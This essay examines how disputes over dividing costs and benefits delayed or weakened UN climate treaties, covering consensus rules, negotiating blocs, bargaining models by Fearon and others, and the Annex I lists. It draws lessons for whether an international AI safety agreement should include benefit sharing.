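# Distributive disputes in climate treaty negotiations and what they suggest for AI safety agreements

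## The UN climate treaties and the question they raise for AI

The 2026 UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November without adopting its main political text, the "Antalya pact", because the European Union and other governments rejected the final draft as too weak. Chris Bowen, the Australian who presided over the negotiations, named disagreements over fossil fuels and climate finance (money for climate action in poorer countries) as obstacles (Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun, 2026, *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal*).

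In a distributive dispute, such as one over finance, governments disagree about how to divide the costs and gains of an agreement, not about whether it is worth having. For more than thirty years, governments in the UN climate talks have argued about who must cut emissions, who pays, and who owes compensation for the damage. Some people who want a treaty on dangerous AI see that record as a warning and would keep any sharing of money or technology out of the treaty. If governments tied an AI safety agreement to redistribution, would it slow down as the climate agreements did? The warning holds only if disputes over shares caused much of the delay in climate talks, and if AI resembles climate in the ways that made those disputes slow.

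An AI safety agreement is an agreement between states to limit, test or monitor dangerous AI development or use. It might cap the computing power used to train one model, or require developers to let foreign inspectors test a model before release. Benefit sharing means giving other countries money, computing power, AI access or know-how derived from advanced AI. For instance, a leading AI state might offer cheap access to its models to any country that accepts inspectors. As of early December 2026, no broad, binding international agreement limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. People therefore draw on other treaties, and the climate treaties are an obvious choice because nearly every state joined them and they have included promises of money from the start.

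### What the three treaties require

Four terms are central to the argument. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air, as when a utility replaces a coal plant with a wind farm. Adaptation means adjusting to the warming that still occurs, as when a coastal city raises its sea wall. Climate finance is money that governments, chiefly those of developed countries, provide or mobilise for mitigation and adaptation in developing countries, such as a German grant towards a sea wall in Bangladesh. Loss and damage is the harm that neither mitigation nor adaptation prevents, such as when seawater comes over the wall and permanently salts the fields, forcing farmers to leave.

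Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (the Convention, or UNFCCC) in 1992. It had 198 parties by late 2025, according to *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports daily on the talks. The treaty's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but the text gives no figure for that level (United Nations, 1992). All parties must report on their emissions and policies. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, developed countries also commit to measures that limit their emissions and must pay the agreed extra cost of climate measures in developing countries.

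Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" how far developed countries deliver the money and technology. Diplomats and scholars call this issue linkage, which means making agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another. It has been part of the climate treaties since the founding text.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added numerical emissions targets, but only for industrialised countries. According to the UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol* page, the targets were binding on 37 of these countries and the European Community, and amounted to an average cut of 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. A second commitment period ran from 2013 to 2020.

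The 2015 Paris Agreement, by contrast, gives every party duties but assigns none of them an emissions target. Under the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. Each government writes its own plan, a "nationally determined contribution" or NDC, and submits a new one every five years that must go beyond the last. It must also pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the plan. On the usual reading, a government that does all this and still misses its own target has broken no obligation. The compliance committee must work in a "non-punitive" manner. *Climate justice*, a CORE Econ teaching text, accordingly describes the agreement as legally binding on procedures but not on targets. Developed countries "shall" provide finance, while other countries are only "encouraged" to, and the finance article specifies no amount.

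### How a COP decides

The parties meet every year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP, usually for about two weeks. They must first agree on an agenda. Before the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, governments proposed a record eight additional items, and the Brazilian presidency got the agenda adopted by moving four of the most contentious into consultations it would run itself. Technical bodies work on draft texts in the first week and forward what they cannot settle to the second. In the closing plenary, the president presents each draft, looks for objections and bangs a gavel.

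Decisions at a COP need consensus, which in UN practice generally means that no party states an objection. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, explains that the parties never chose this rule. The draft rules of procedure for the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, as is ordinary in UN treaties. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters, advised by US lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests, opposed any voting on matters of substance. Donor countries, above all the United States and France, insisted on consensus for decisions about money, while developing countries wanted votes, which they would always win. A compromise requiring majorities of both donors and recipients failed because the United States and some EU countries would not accept it.

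So a dispute over who controls the money helped produce the procedure that has governed every later dispute over money. It was probably the lesser cause, since Depledge traces the deadlock mainly to deliberate obstruction by the oil exporters. The deadlock has lasted. The UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) prints the voting provision, rule 42, in square brackets, which mark text the parties have not agreed, and at Belém they again applied all the draft rules except that one.

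It is unclear how many objections it takes to stop a decision, and much depends on who objects and how willing the conference president is to overrule them. Six countries openly opposed the Copenhagen Accord in 2009, and the COP did not formally adopt it. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican president of the conference overruled Bolivia, arguing that consensus does not mean unanimity. In Doha in 2012, the president ignored Russia's raised nameplate, and the French president of the Paris conference gavelled the agreement through without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak.

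*Climate negotiations under scrutiny* (2025), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, draws on the literature and interviews with participants and finds that the consensus rule and overloaded agendas often lead to lowest-common-denominator decisions. Depledge largely agrees, but points out that the parties adopted Kyoto and Paris without voting. Voting also has limits. The treaties already allow amendment by a three-quarters majority, but an amendment binds only the governments that ratify it, and an outvoted government can leave.

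### What the main blocs want

Governments negotiate in groups, and many belong to several at once.

The European Union presses for deeper emission cuts and explicit language on leaving fossil fuels. At Belém it offered to "move beyond their comfort zone" on adaptation finance if the conference delivered on mitigation, an unusually open proposal to trade one for the other.

The United States is the second largest emitter today and the largest in history, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. It has usually worked with Japan, Canada, Australia and other developed countries outside the EU, a bloc the UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* page calls the Umbrella Group. The United States has wanted donors to keep control of the money, and rich nations generally want China and India to accept strict monitoring, as the University of Leeds' *The climate tug of war* describes. The United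 States left the Paris Agreement under the first Trump administration and rejoined in February 2021. A 2025 United Nations notice titled *United States of America* dates its second exit from Paris to 27 January 2026, and a 2026 notice with the same title dates its exit from the Convention itself to 27 February 2027.

The G77 and China, the largest bloc, has more than 130 developing countries, and its main demand is money. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025) records that the bloc called the current goal of $300 billion a year insufficient in its opening statement at Belém. A subgroup, the Like-Minded Developing Countries, goes further and wants developed countries to reach net zero by 2030 to leave others more room to emit. But Jennifer Allan of the International Institute for Sustainable Development told AFP, in a report that VOA Africa carried, that developing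 countries are "rarely unified" and that their common front on loss and damage was an exception.

Small island states, most of which also belong to the G77, face losing territory to the sea. Their alliance, AOSIS, proposed a draft protocol with binding targets for developed countries before the 1995 conference, and later helped get the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement. At Belém it asked for a plan, backed by finance, to close the gap between national climate plans and that goal.

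Oil exporters, many of them G77 members, resist any wording directed at fossil fuels. At Belém, the Arab Group declared that text targeting any sector of their economies was "off the table". Their position is hard to classify. The dispute is distributive if an exporter would drop its objection in return for compensation. But if no affordable payment would satisfy the exporter, it opposes the agreement itself, and taking redistribution off the agenda would not remove its objection.

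### Timeline, 1992 to 2026

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Governments adopt the Convention, which enters into force in March 1994. |
| 1995 | The first COP, in Berlin, opens the talks that lead to Kyoto and fails to settle a voting rule. |
| 1997 | Parties adopt the Kyoto Protocol, which enters into force in February 2005. |
| 2009 | The Copenhagen conference ends without formal adoption of its accord. |
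| 2010 | Parties in Cancún agree to create the Green Climate Fund. |
| 2012 | The Doha Amendment extends Kyoto to 2020. |
| 2015 | Parties adopt the Paris Agreement, which enters into force in November 2016. |
| 2021 | Parties in Glasgow finish the detailed rules for Paris. |
| 2022 | Parties in Sharm el-Sheikh establish a fund for loss and damage. |
| 2023 | In Dubai, parties call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels" in energy systems. |
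| 2024 | In Baku, parties set a finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. |
| 2025 | The main decision at Belém omits fossil fuels, despite wide support for including them. |
| 2026 | The United States leaves the Paris Agreement in January, and the Antalya pact fails in November. |

### Three effects that the word "delay" covers

The claim that distributive disputes cause delay could mean that they postpone a deal for years, that they lead negotiators to weaken a deal to get it through, or that they hold up single items while others proceed. Each leaves different evidence in the record.

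Delay is the easiest loss to measure. The Convention dates from 1992, and the first period in which any country owed a numerical cut under Kyoto began sixteen years later, in 2008. After the failure in Copenhagen, governments needed six more years to reach the Paris Agreement. The causes of the delay are harder to identify. More than seven of the first sixteen years passed between Kyoto's adoption and its entry into force, a stage that depends on ratification at home as well as on bargaining at the conference. The same stage took under eleven months for Paris.

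Thinning means reaching an agreement on time by weakening or removing its demanding parts. In Glasgow in 2021, the draft called for a "phaseout" of coal, but the parties changed this to "phase down" after last-minute objections, principally from China, India and South Africa. The conference still produced its decision, so thinning can't be detected from the timing of an agreement. Measuring it requires comparing the final text with a stronger one that the parties would otherwise have accepted. Early drafts are a poor guide to what the parties would have accepted, because they include demands that their sponsors expect to give up.

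Parties often block items because they lose little by doing so. Under draft rule 16, any item that a session does not finish goes automatically onto the agenda of the next. The parties adopted much of the Paris rulebook in Katowice in 2018 without the rules for carbon markets under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, failed again to agree on those rules in Madrid in 2019, and finished them only in Glasgow. Many decisions passed even in Antalya, though Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes most of them as limited or procedural. The programme on raising mitigation ambition rolled over to the next year, according to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that faults the EU for the collapse.

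Negotiators can trade one of these effects for another. A conference president who is short of time may avoid losing a year by weakening the text or setting the disputed item aside. The choice would matter a great deal for an AI safety agreement. Suppose governments tied limits on dangerous training runs to benefit sharing, then disagreed about the benefits. If only the benefit-sharing clause stalled, the limits could still take effect on time, provided that no government had made its consent to them depend on the benefits. If negotiators instead loosened the limits to win over countries that felt short-changed, the treaty would also arrive on time, but it would restrain dangerous training runs less.

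## How bargaining over shares delays or prevents a deal

Governments that disagree about how to share the benefits of a treaty can fail to sign it for two reasons. Their demands may add up to more than the treaty is worth, so that no terms would satisfy everyone. Or acceptable terms may exist, but each government refuses them because it hopes to get better ones by waiting. The two cases are easy to confuse because the session ends without a text in both, but they call for different remedies. More time may help if governments are only holding out, since they may give in once the delay does them enough harm, but it doesn't help if their demands exceed the total gain.

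### When demands exceed the surplus

An agreement's surplus is the parties' total gain from having it rather than no agreement. Suppose a rich state and a poor state are negotiating a treaty to cut emissions. The treaty would spare the rich state $100 billion in climate damage and cost it $40 billion. It would spare the poor state $60 billion in damage and cost it $70 billion. The surplus is therefore $50 billion, or $160 billion in avoided damage minus $110 billion in costs. But the poor state would lose $10 billion by signing unless the rich state compensated it.

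| Payment from rich to poor ($ billion) | Rich state's net gain | Poor state's net gain | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −10 | The poor state |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | Nobody |
| 35 | 25 | 25 | Nobody |
| 60 | 0 | 50 | Nobody |
| 80 | −20 | 70 | The rich state |

Any payment from $10 billion to $60 billion leaves both states at least as well off as they would be without a treaty. But suppose the poor state's voters want compensation for a century of the rich state's emissions, and will not let their government sign for less than $80 billion. Then no payment is acceptable to both states, because the rich state would rather live with the warming than pay more than $60 billion.

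*International Paretianism* (Posner and Weisbach, 2013) turns this reasoning into a general test for climate treaties. A treaty passes if at least one state gains by joining and no state that joins ends up worse off than under the status quo. Each government judges for itself whether its state would gain. The name refers to the Pareto standard, a similar test of whether a policy is good for individuals. Posner and Weisbach present their version as a limit on what negotiators can achieve, and insist that it is not a principle of justice. They compare it to a constraint on tax design. An income tax that relied on voluntary declarations, with no audits or penalties, might be fair if everyone were honest, but it is not worth recommending because people would hide their income.

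Their evidence comes from other treaties. Governments sign agreements on extradition, taxes, embassies and fisheries because each expects something in return, and nearly every international institution lets a state veto, opt out of or ignore what it dislikes. They argue that even the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer passed a strict cost-benefit test for the United States. They conclude that negotiators should stop trying to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth through a climate treaty.

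The surplus from cutting emissions may be very large, but it is finite, while there is no limit to the moral claims people can make. In *Fairness in International Environmental Law*, a reply to two critics, Posner predicts gridlock once negotiators accept that a treaty must be fair, because people have endless, conflicting moral intuitions. He points out that leaders who negotiate arms control or economic cooperation rarely try to settle historical grievances and usually work hard to push them aside.

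The test allows payments, so this conclusion is narrower than it first appears. In the example, a transfer of $35 billion passes. A payment fails if it is so large that the payer would prefer no treaty. Posner and Weisbach say the surplus could compensate states that would otherwise lose from a treaty, but they leave open how to divide it.

Compensation alone could involve enormous sums. In *Should We Stop the COPs?*, the economists Bourlès, Laurent-Lucchetti and Rochet (2026) applied much the same constraint to data from 69 countries, looking for the treaty that would cut emissions most without leaving any country worse off than it is now. In their main scenario, a uniform carbon price of $250 a tonne would cut global emissions by about 35%. The treaty would also require transfers of about $2.5 trillion a year, or 3% of world GDP, mostly from rich countries with low emissions relative to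 their output to emerging economies such as China and India. That is more than eight times the Baku goal of $300 billion a year. Bourlès and colleagues call redistribution "a feasibility condition", while Posner and Weisbach drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same premise.

The two results are compatible. The treaty that Bourlès and colleagues describe spends the whole surplus on deeper cuts, so every country ends up exactly as well off as before and the gap between rich and poor remains. Its transfers compensate countries for lost output, which Posner and Weisbach would allow. A less ambitious treaty would need smaller transfers. Cleaner technology would allow deeper cuts. In one simulation, a 10% fall in emissions per unit of output in the more carbon-intensive economies raised the achievable global cut to about 45%. These figures depend on rough estimates of how much each government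 cares about the climate, inferred from its taxes. But transfers are hard to avoid if the cheapest cuts are in countries that gain little from making them.

### Whether fairness is part of a state's interest

The philosopher Jamieson (2013), in *Climate Change, Consequentialism, and the Road Ahead*, objects that the test either rules out almost nothing or is false. If a state's interest is whatever its government believes it to be, even a hugely redistributive treaty could pass, because a government might regard the welfare of everyone on earth as part of its own interest. If interest means economic gain, the test does rule out such treaties, but states often act against their economic interests. They fight costly wars against drugs and terrorism, or for democracy in remote places. A defender can always suppose that these wars bring some hidden economic benefit, but then no conduct could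 count against the principle, and negotiators would learn nothing from it.

Posner and Weisbach accept part of this. They agree that a state's interests can include ethical ones, and that finding out which interests a state has takes evidence. Their claim then becomes a generalisation that states seldom give up much wealth for foreigners, so a treaty that requires them to will probably fail. Lefkowitz (2023), in *Political Feasibility and a Global Climate Treaty*, defends the principle in this form, as a consequence of people's "extremely limited altruism" towards foreigners.

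Jamieson answers that the whole argument now depends on the generalisation, and that Posner and Weisbach offer little evidence for it. He seems right. A negotiator can learn from their principle that a limit exists, but not whether it is 0.1% or 3% of a donor's GDP. Still, the two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Jamieson grants that there are practical limits on how much a treaty can redistribute and still win universal acceptance. He also says that many climate ethicists, himself included, oppose using a climate treaty to redistribute wealth generally.

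Many of them do want rich countries to carry more of the cost of dealing with the climate. In *Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach, Climate Change Justice*, a 2016 review of the pair's book, the philosopher Kelleher complains that they treat this as the same demand as global redistribution. One can think that a climate treaty should deal only with climate and still think that the richest states should bear the largest burden because they are most able to. Kelleher also objects to where the test could lead. Posner and Weisbach accepted that very poor and vulnerable countries, such as Bangladesh, might have to pay rich ones, such as the United States, if the rich state had little to fear from warming, faced high costs for cuts, and would sign only if others made it worthwhile.

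A treaty like that could easily fail the test from the other side, because governments that think they are owed money may refuse a deal that gives them none, even if it would leave them richer than no deal. Posner and Weisbach suppose, for the sake of argument, that voters in India sincerely insist on receiving wealth beyond the climate benefits, and they count this demand as part of India's interest. If the demand exceeds the treaty's surplus, no treaty is possible, and India might as well ask the United States for $100 billion in return for nothing. A demand within the surplus does not rule out a treaty.

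Their answer is consistent, but it weakens the advice to leave redistribution out. If Indian voters really would reject a treaty without it, leaving it out would end the talks as surely as an impossible demand would. The advice helps only where governments would settle for less than they ask. Bernstein (2015), in *Climate Change and Justice*, goes further and argues that a treaty that shares burdens fairly would do better on the feasibility test than one that ignores fairness. She thinks governments disagree about ethics but might all accept terms that each can justify to the others. But her argument is mostly about what reasonable states should accept, and it does not show that the governments at a COP would accept such a treaty.

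Posner and Weisbach also raise an objection to their own argument, and it bears more on delay than anything their critics say. If states are self-interested, each will want as much of the surplus as it can get, not just to come out slightly ahead. Posner and Weisbach call this "a coherent objection" and admit that they do not know whether it is correct. They suggest that voters might punish a government for a treaty that leaves them worse off than today, but not for one that leaves them with less than they could have won. They add that even if this is wrong, a treaty with unfair shares would still cut emissions and be better than none. That is true once a treaty exists, but if every government wants the largest share, they may spend years fighting over it before anyone signs.

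### When each government waits for the other

In the two-state example, any payment from $10 billion to $60 billion leaves both sides at least as well off as having no treaty, but the feasibility test gives them no way to choose among these payments. The best-known model of how such a choice can be delayed is in Fearon (1998), *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*.

In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, but both prefer either deal to none. This leads to what game theorists call a war of attrition, in which each state holds out, even though delay leaves it worse off, until one gives up and accepts the deal the other prefers. Once they agree, each is still tempted to cheat. He assumes that if one state cheats, both stop cooperating for good.

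The average delay depends on a few quantities:

- x and y are the two deals, each expressed as the share of the yearly gains that goes to state 1. State 2 gets the rest, 1 − x or 1 − y. Because x is larger than y, state 1 wants x and state 2 wants y.
- c1 and c2 are what each state loses in every year without a deal, in the same units, so that a cost of 0.5 equals half of the yearly gains.
- r is the discount rate. At r = 0.05, a state values a benefit a year from now about 5% less than the same benefit today. The lower r is, the more the state cares about the future.
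- T is the average time until one state concedes.

Fearon's result is:

T = (x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

For example, suppose the gap is wide, with x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, and let r = 0.05 and both costs be 0.5. If state 1 holds out until state 2 concedes, it gets 0.9 a year instead of 0.1. Discounted at 5%, the extra 0.8 a year is worth 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 today, or sixteen times the whole yearly gain from the treaty.

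By waiting another year, state 1 loses the 0.1 it could have had by conceding and another 0.5 from having no deal, or 0.6 in total. It would wait if state 2 were very likely to concede soon, and concede at once if state 2 were very unlikely to. It is indifferent only if state 2 concedes at a rate of 0.6 / 16, or 3.75% a year. State 2 makes the same calculation about state 1. In the equilibrium that Fearon describes, each concedes at exactly the rate that keeps the other indifferent. Together they concede at a rate of 7.5% a year, so the average wait is 1 / 0.075, or about 13.3 years.

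With a narrow gap, for example x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, the prize is worth only 4, and a state loses 0.9 for each year it waits. Each state concedes at a rate of 22.5% a year, so the average wait is about 2.2 years. The gap is a quarter the size of the wide one, and the wait is a sixth as long. A wide gap lengthens the wait because it makes the prize bigger and leaves the loser with so small a share that it gains little by conceding early.

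Individual disputes vary a lot around these averages. With the wide gap, half the disputes would end within about nine years, but more than a fifth would last more than twenty.

### Why a longer horizon means a longer wait

Political scientists had generally argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can then punish the other for cheating. Fearon agrees that this makes a deal easier to keep, but shows that it can also make the deal harder to reach. The table gives the results for other discount rates, with both costs still at 0.5.

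| Discount rate r | Average wait, gap of 0.2 | Average wait, gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.05 | 2.2 years | 13.3 years |
| 0.02 | 5.6 years | 33.3 years |

A government that cares about the distant future has more to gain from holding out for better terms, because it will benefit from them for decades. It also loses little by signing next year instead of this year. Both sides therefore hold out longer. Fearon finds the same when the gains last only for a fixed period. Central banks that need to rescue a currency this month have no time to hold out over terms, while states writing rules they expect to live under indefinitely have strong reasons to do so.

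Climate treaties are best grouped with rules that last indefinitely. Governments expect the division of effort to shape their economies for generations, and they seldom face a last chance to settle because unfinished items roll over from one COP to the next. On Fearon's account, these conditions make a long delay likely.

Higher costs of having no deal, by contrast, shorten the wait. If both costs rise from 0.5 to 2, the average wait for the wide gap falls from 13.3 years to 3.8. Climate damage is a cost of this kind, but much of it arrives decades after the emissions, and a government that discounts the future or expects to lose office may give it little weight. Delay also affects countries differently. Each year without an agreement does heavy damage to a low-lying island state, while an oil exporter may even gain from the wait.

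The formula holds only if neither state concedes at the very start. The model also has equilibria in which one side concedes immediately with some probability, which shortens the average delay. Fearon therefore predicts long standoffs in only some cases. In one of his examples, where the winner does only 20% better than the loser and the discount rate is 10%, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time even in the slowest equilibrium.

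States also fight over shares only if both expect the deal to hold. If only one of the two deals would hold despite the temptation to cheat, they have nothing to fight over. If neither would, governments have no reason to bargain seriously, and Fearon expects them to sign vague or framework agreements, talk about monitoring, or not negotiate at all. Under the Paris Agreement a government faces no penalty for missing its emissions target, so some of the vagueness in climate texts may come from doubts that anyone would keep a stricter deal, rather than from a fight over shares.

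Fearon's evidence comes mostly from case studies of trade, arms and finance. Researchers who studied the 1978 Bonn economic summit, for example, found little sign that fear of cheating held up the talks, and work on macroeconomic coordination points to arguments over who should bear the burden of adjustment. But he warns that these cases are a biased sample. Governments rarely open serious talks where they expect cheating, so the talks scholars can study are those where shares were likely to be the main problem. He also lists other reasons international talks are slow, including the complexity of the issues, scientific disagreement and the time leaders need to build support at home.

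### If the parties can split the difference

The model's weakest assumption is that only two deals exist. In reality, a government that cannot get 0.9 can ask for 0.7 or offer a side payment. If both sides can make counter-offers freely and know each other's position, the delay may disappear.

*North-South Climate Change Negotiations* (Caparrós, Péreau and Tazdaït, 2004) models this bargaining for climate finance. In the model, the industrialised countries (the North) bargain as one bloc with the developing countries (the South) over how much the North will pay for emission cuts in the South. The two sides take turns making offers, and each prefers an early deal. Suppose the South's cuts are worth $100 billion to the North, and the South will not make them for less than $40 billion. The two sides then have a surplus of $60 billion to divide. If the South's minimum were above $100 billion,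 there would be no deal.

Suppose each side values a deal in the next round at 90% of the same deal now. If the North makes the first offer, it proposes about $68.4 billion. If the South does, it asks for about $71.6 billion. In both cases the other side accepts at once, because the side that goes first can work out what the other would get by refusing and leaves it just enough to accept. They split the surplus nearly evenly, and neither gains anything by waiting.

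This result seriously weakens the simple argument that disputes over money cause delay. Money is easy to divide, so governments that knew each other's limits could settle almost any dispute about an amount in the first session.

Fearon gives some reasons why governments might still behave as if they had only two options. A new offer may take a lot of work, because a leader has to get domestic ministries and interest groups to agree to it. That fits the climate talks fairly well, where the G77 and China must first settle a joint position. Some questions are also hard to divide. Negotiators can split a sum of money at any point, but there are few intermediate answers to whether a state is liable for past damage.

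### What hidden information adds

Governments usually don't know each other's limits and have good reason to exaggerate their own. In a second version of his model, Fearon assumes that each state knows its own cost of going without a deal but can only guess at the other's. Each cost lies between 1 and 2, and the winner takes the whole yearly gain. A state with cost c then holds out for (1/r) × ln[c / 2(c − 1)] years. At r = 0.05, a state with a cost of 2 gives up immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about eight years, and one with a cost of 1.1 for about 34.

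Any government can claim that it does not mind a delay, so it convinces the other side by waiting longer than a government that did mind would be willing to. The state that loses least from having no deal can hold out longest, and so it gets the better terms.

Fearon gives the average delay in this version as (ln 8 − 1)/r, or about 22 years at r = 0.05, but that is the average time at which the more stubborn state would have given up. The dispute ends when the other state gives up, which by his formula for holding out takes (1 − ln 2)/r on average, or about six years. His main point still holds, since the delay grows as r shrinks. But the corrected figure shows that hidden information need not lengthen the wait, because if both states had a known cost of 1.5, the earlier formula would give an average of 6.7 years. Hidden information does add a reason to wait that can survive even when the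 states are free to compromise.

Theorists disagree about how long parties take to agree when delay does them little harm. Fearon reports that in some models with hidden information and free offers, agreement comes almost at once as the harm from delay shrinks, while in others the wait grows without limit. In the second group, stubborn parties use delay to signal that they need a good offer, and the less delay harms them, the longer they must wait to send the same signal.

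Caparrós and colleagues find that a deal can be delayed, but never beyond the second round, when the North does not know whether the lowest payment the South will accept is high or low. The North can offer enough at the start to satisfy even a demanding South, or it can offer less, which a South with a low minimum accepts and a demanding one refuses. After a refusal, the demanding South names its price and the North pays it. The delay is the time the North needs to learn which minimum the South has. They add that this result holds only if the minimum can take just two values.

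They also find that a bloc gains power when the agreement cannot work without it. The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by industrialised countries accounting for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions. When the United States pulled out, Russia's ratification became indispensable and its bargaining power rose sharply. In their model, two developing-country blocs that are both indispensable do better by negotiating separately, and a bloc with high demands may then accept a delay to show that its demands are serious. When a COP decides by consensus, many more governments are indispensable, at least formally.

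### How a low first offer postpones a deal

*Bargaining over a climate deal* (Courtois and Tazdaït, 2011) studies talks that can fail for good. The North offers the South money to stop deforestation. If the South refuses, the North makes one more offer in a second round, and if the South refuses again, the talks collapse. Waiting a round also does irreversible damage to both sides.

In the earlier example, protecting the forests is worth $100 billion to the North, and a round of delay costs each side $5 billion in damage. The South's minimum is either $40 billion or $70 billion, and the North thinks there is a 30% chance that it is the higher one. The North could pay $70 billion now and be sure of gaining $30 billion. But there is a 70% chance that $40 billion would be enough, and then the North would gain $60 billion. That gamble is worth $42 billion on average, so the North makes a lower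 offer. Courtois and Tazdaït call such a North "hard". If it thought the South's minimum was more likely to be $70 billion, it would pay that, and the deal would be immediate.

The hard North's offer depends on how much the two sides care about the next round. If they value a gain in the next round at only 40% of the same gain now, the North opens with $52 billion. A South with the low minimum accepts, because holding out for more would be worth no more to it today. A demanding South refuses, and the deal comes one round late at $75 billion, which covers its minimum and the damage from the wait.

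Now suppose that both sides are patient and value a gain in the next round at 95% of the same gain now. A South with the low minimum would turn down anything under $68.5 billion if it expected $75 billion later, so buying it off early would cost almost as much as paying the full $70 billion. The North therefore offers $40 billion, and in the last round raises this only to $45 billion to cover the damage. A South with the high minimum refuses both offers and the talks collapse, although a payment of $70 billion would have left the North $30 billion better off and the South no worse off. With these figures, the chance of this outcome is 30%.

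As in Fearon's model, patience makes a deal harder to reach. Caparrós and colleagues don't specify how long a bargaining round lasts, but Courtois and Tazdaït think of a round as roughly the ten years between one major climate agreement and the next. If so, one offer that is too low could delay a deal by a decade.

The assumption that the South can only accept or refuse an offer fits payments for forests better than the wider talks, where developing countries propose sums themselves. But the central problem remains in the wider talks, because donors could not reliably tell, when the G77 and China called the $300 billion goal insufficient, whether it was below the minimum those countries would accept or they were bargaining for more.

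None of these economists tested their models against the record of the negotiations. The models show that rational governments can fail to reach a deal that would benefit all of them, but not how often this has happened at a COP.

### What dropping payments would change

In Fearon's model, a narrower dispute ends sooner. If following the advice to keep money out of a treaty shrank the gap between the rival deals from 0.8 to 0.2, the average wait would fall from 13.3 years to 2.2. That is a strong reason to drop the payments, provided the parties still have a deal worth signing.

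In the two-state example, the poor state loses $10 billion by joining without a payment, so it stays out and the short negotiation produces no deal. The advice is therefore safe only if every state whose consent matters would gain from the treaty's other terms alone. That depends on the treaty, and for emission cuts the figures from Bourlès and colleagues suggest that many large emitters would not gain.

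Dropping payments also removes the easiest way to compromise. Suppose two governments disagree over something they cannot split, such as whether one of them must accept a binding limit. They could settle the dispute by agreeing on a payment, but if payments are ruled out, one of them has to give way. That returns them to the war of attrition, even if both would gain from the treaty without being paid.

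## Differentiated responsibilities and the two lists of countries

Early in the climate talks, the parties sorted countries into two groups. Countries on one list were expected to cut emissions, and everyone else was exempt. Some negotiators proposed dividing responsibility more finely, by date, income or emissions per person, but governments argued over the boundary between the two groups from the first COP in 1995 until the Paris conference of 2015.

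### From a principle to a list

The lists grew out of the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), which holds that all states must protect the climate, but in different degrees. Under Article 3.1 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, governments should act "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries "should take the lead". A country's obligations thus depend on both its contribution to the problem and its means of dealing with it. In the preamble, the parties also recognised that developing countries' share of global emissions would grow as they met their social and development needs. These passages don't name any countries, and by either measure a country that grew richer and emitted more would owe more over time.

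The annexes to the Convention instead list countries by name. Annex I covers the states that belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 1992, together with Russia and other formerly communist states in Europe. Annex II covers only the OECD members, which must also provide money and technology. Parties outside Annex I are called "non-Annex I". *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023) lists some results that are hard to defend on principle. Turkey, as an OECD member, had a duty to help pay for climate measures in Saudi Arabia, where income per person was about twice as high. Singapore, Qatar and Kuwait were outside Annex I. The Convention has no test of income or emissions that would move a country from one list to the other. The lists are as hard to amend as the treaty, so just over a quarter of the parties can block a change.

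At first, little depended on whether a country was in Annex I. Sue Biniaz, the lead US climate lawyer for nearly three decades, recalls in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026) that Annex I countries had only a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The US Senate approved the Convention by voice vote, with hardly any opposition.

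Rich and poor countries were already in dispute before the lists existed. For *Thirty years on*, Weinger (2023) worked through hundreds of hours of recordings of the negotiations that produced the Convention. He describes a 1990 world climate conference in Geneva where many delegates from industrial states talked about unsettled science, while those from developing states talked about power, inequality and poverty.

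### Berlin, the Senate and Kyoto

By the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, many governments wanted something stronger than the Convention's aim. According to Biniaz, the Europeans wanted binding targets, and the United States disliked that only Annex I countries faced any constraint.

Developing countries refused to take on binding cuts. They argued that developed countries bore the historical responsibility, that their own priority was development and ending poverty, and that they could less afford reductions, according to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*. The Berlin Mandate opened talks on stronger commitments for Annex I countries, and governments agreed to introduce no new commitments for developing countries, according to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996). People came to call this the Berlin "firewall". Developed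 countries had agreed in 1992 to take the lead, and now they would be acting alone, at least for the next round.

In July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, *S. Res. 98* (1997), which set two conditions for signing any climate agreement. An agreement that imposed new limits on Annex I countries also had to contain "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period", and no agreement could seriously harm the US economy. The senators named China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea among the exempt countries, and cited a forecast that developing countries' emissions would overtake those of the OECD as early as 2015.

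The resolution had no legal force. But a treaty needs 67 of the Senate's 100 votes, so President Clinton would have had to change the minds of more than sixty senators who had just voted for the resolution.

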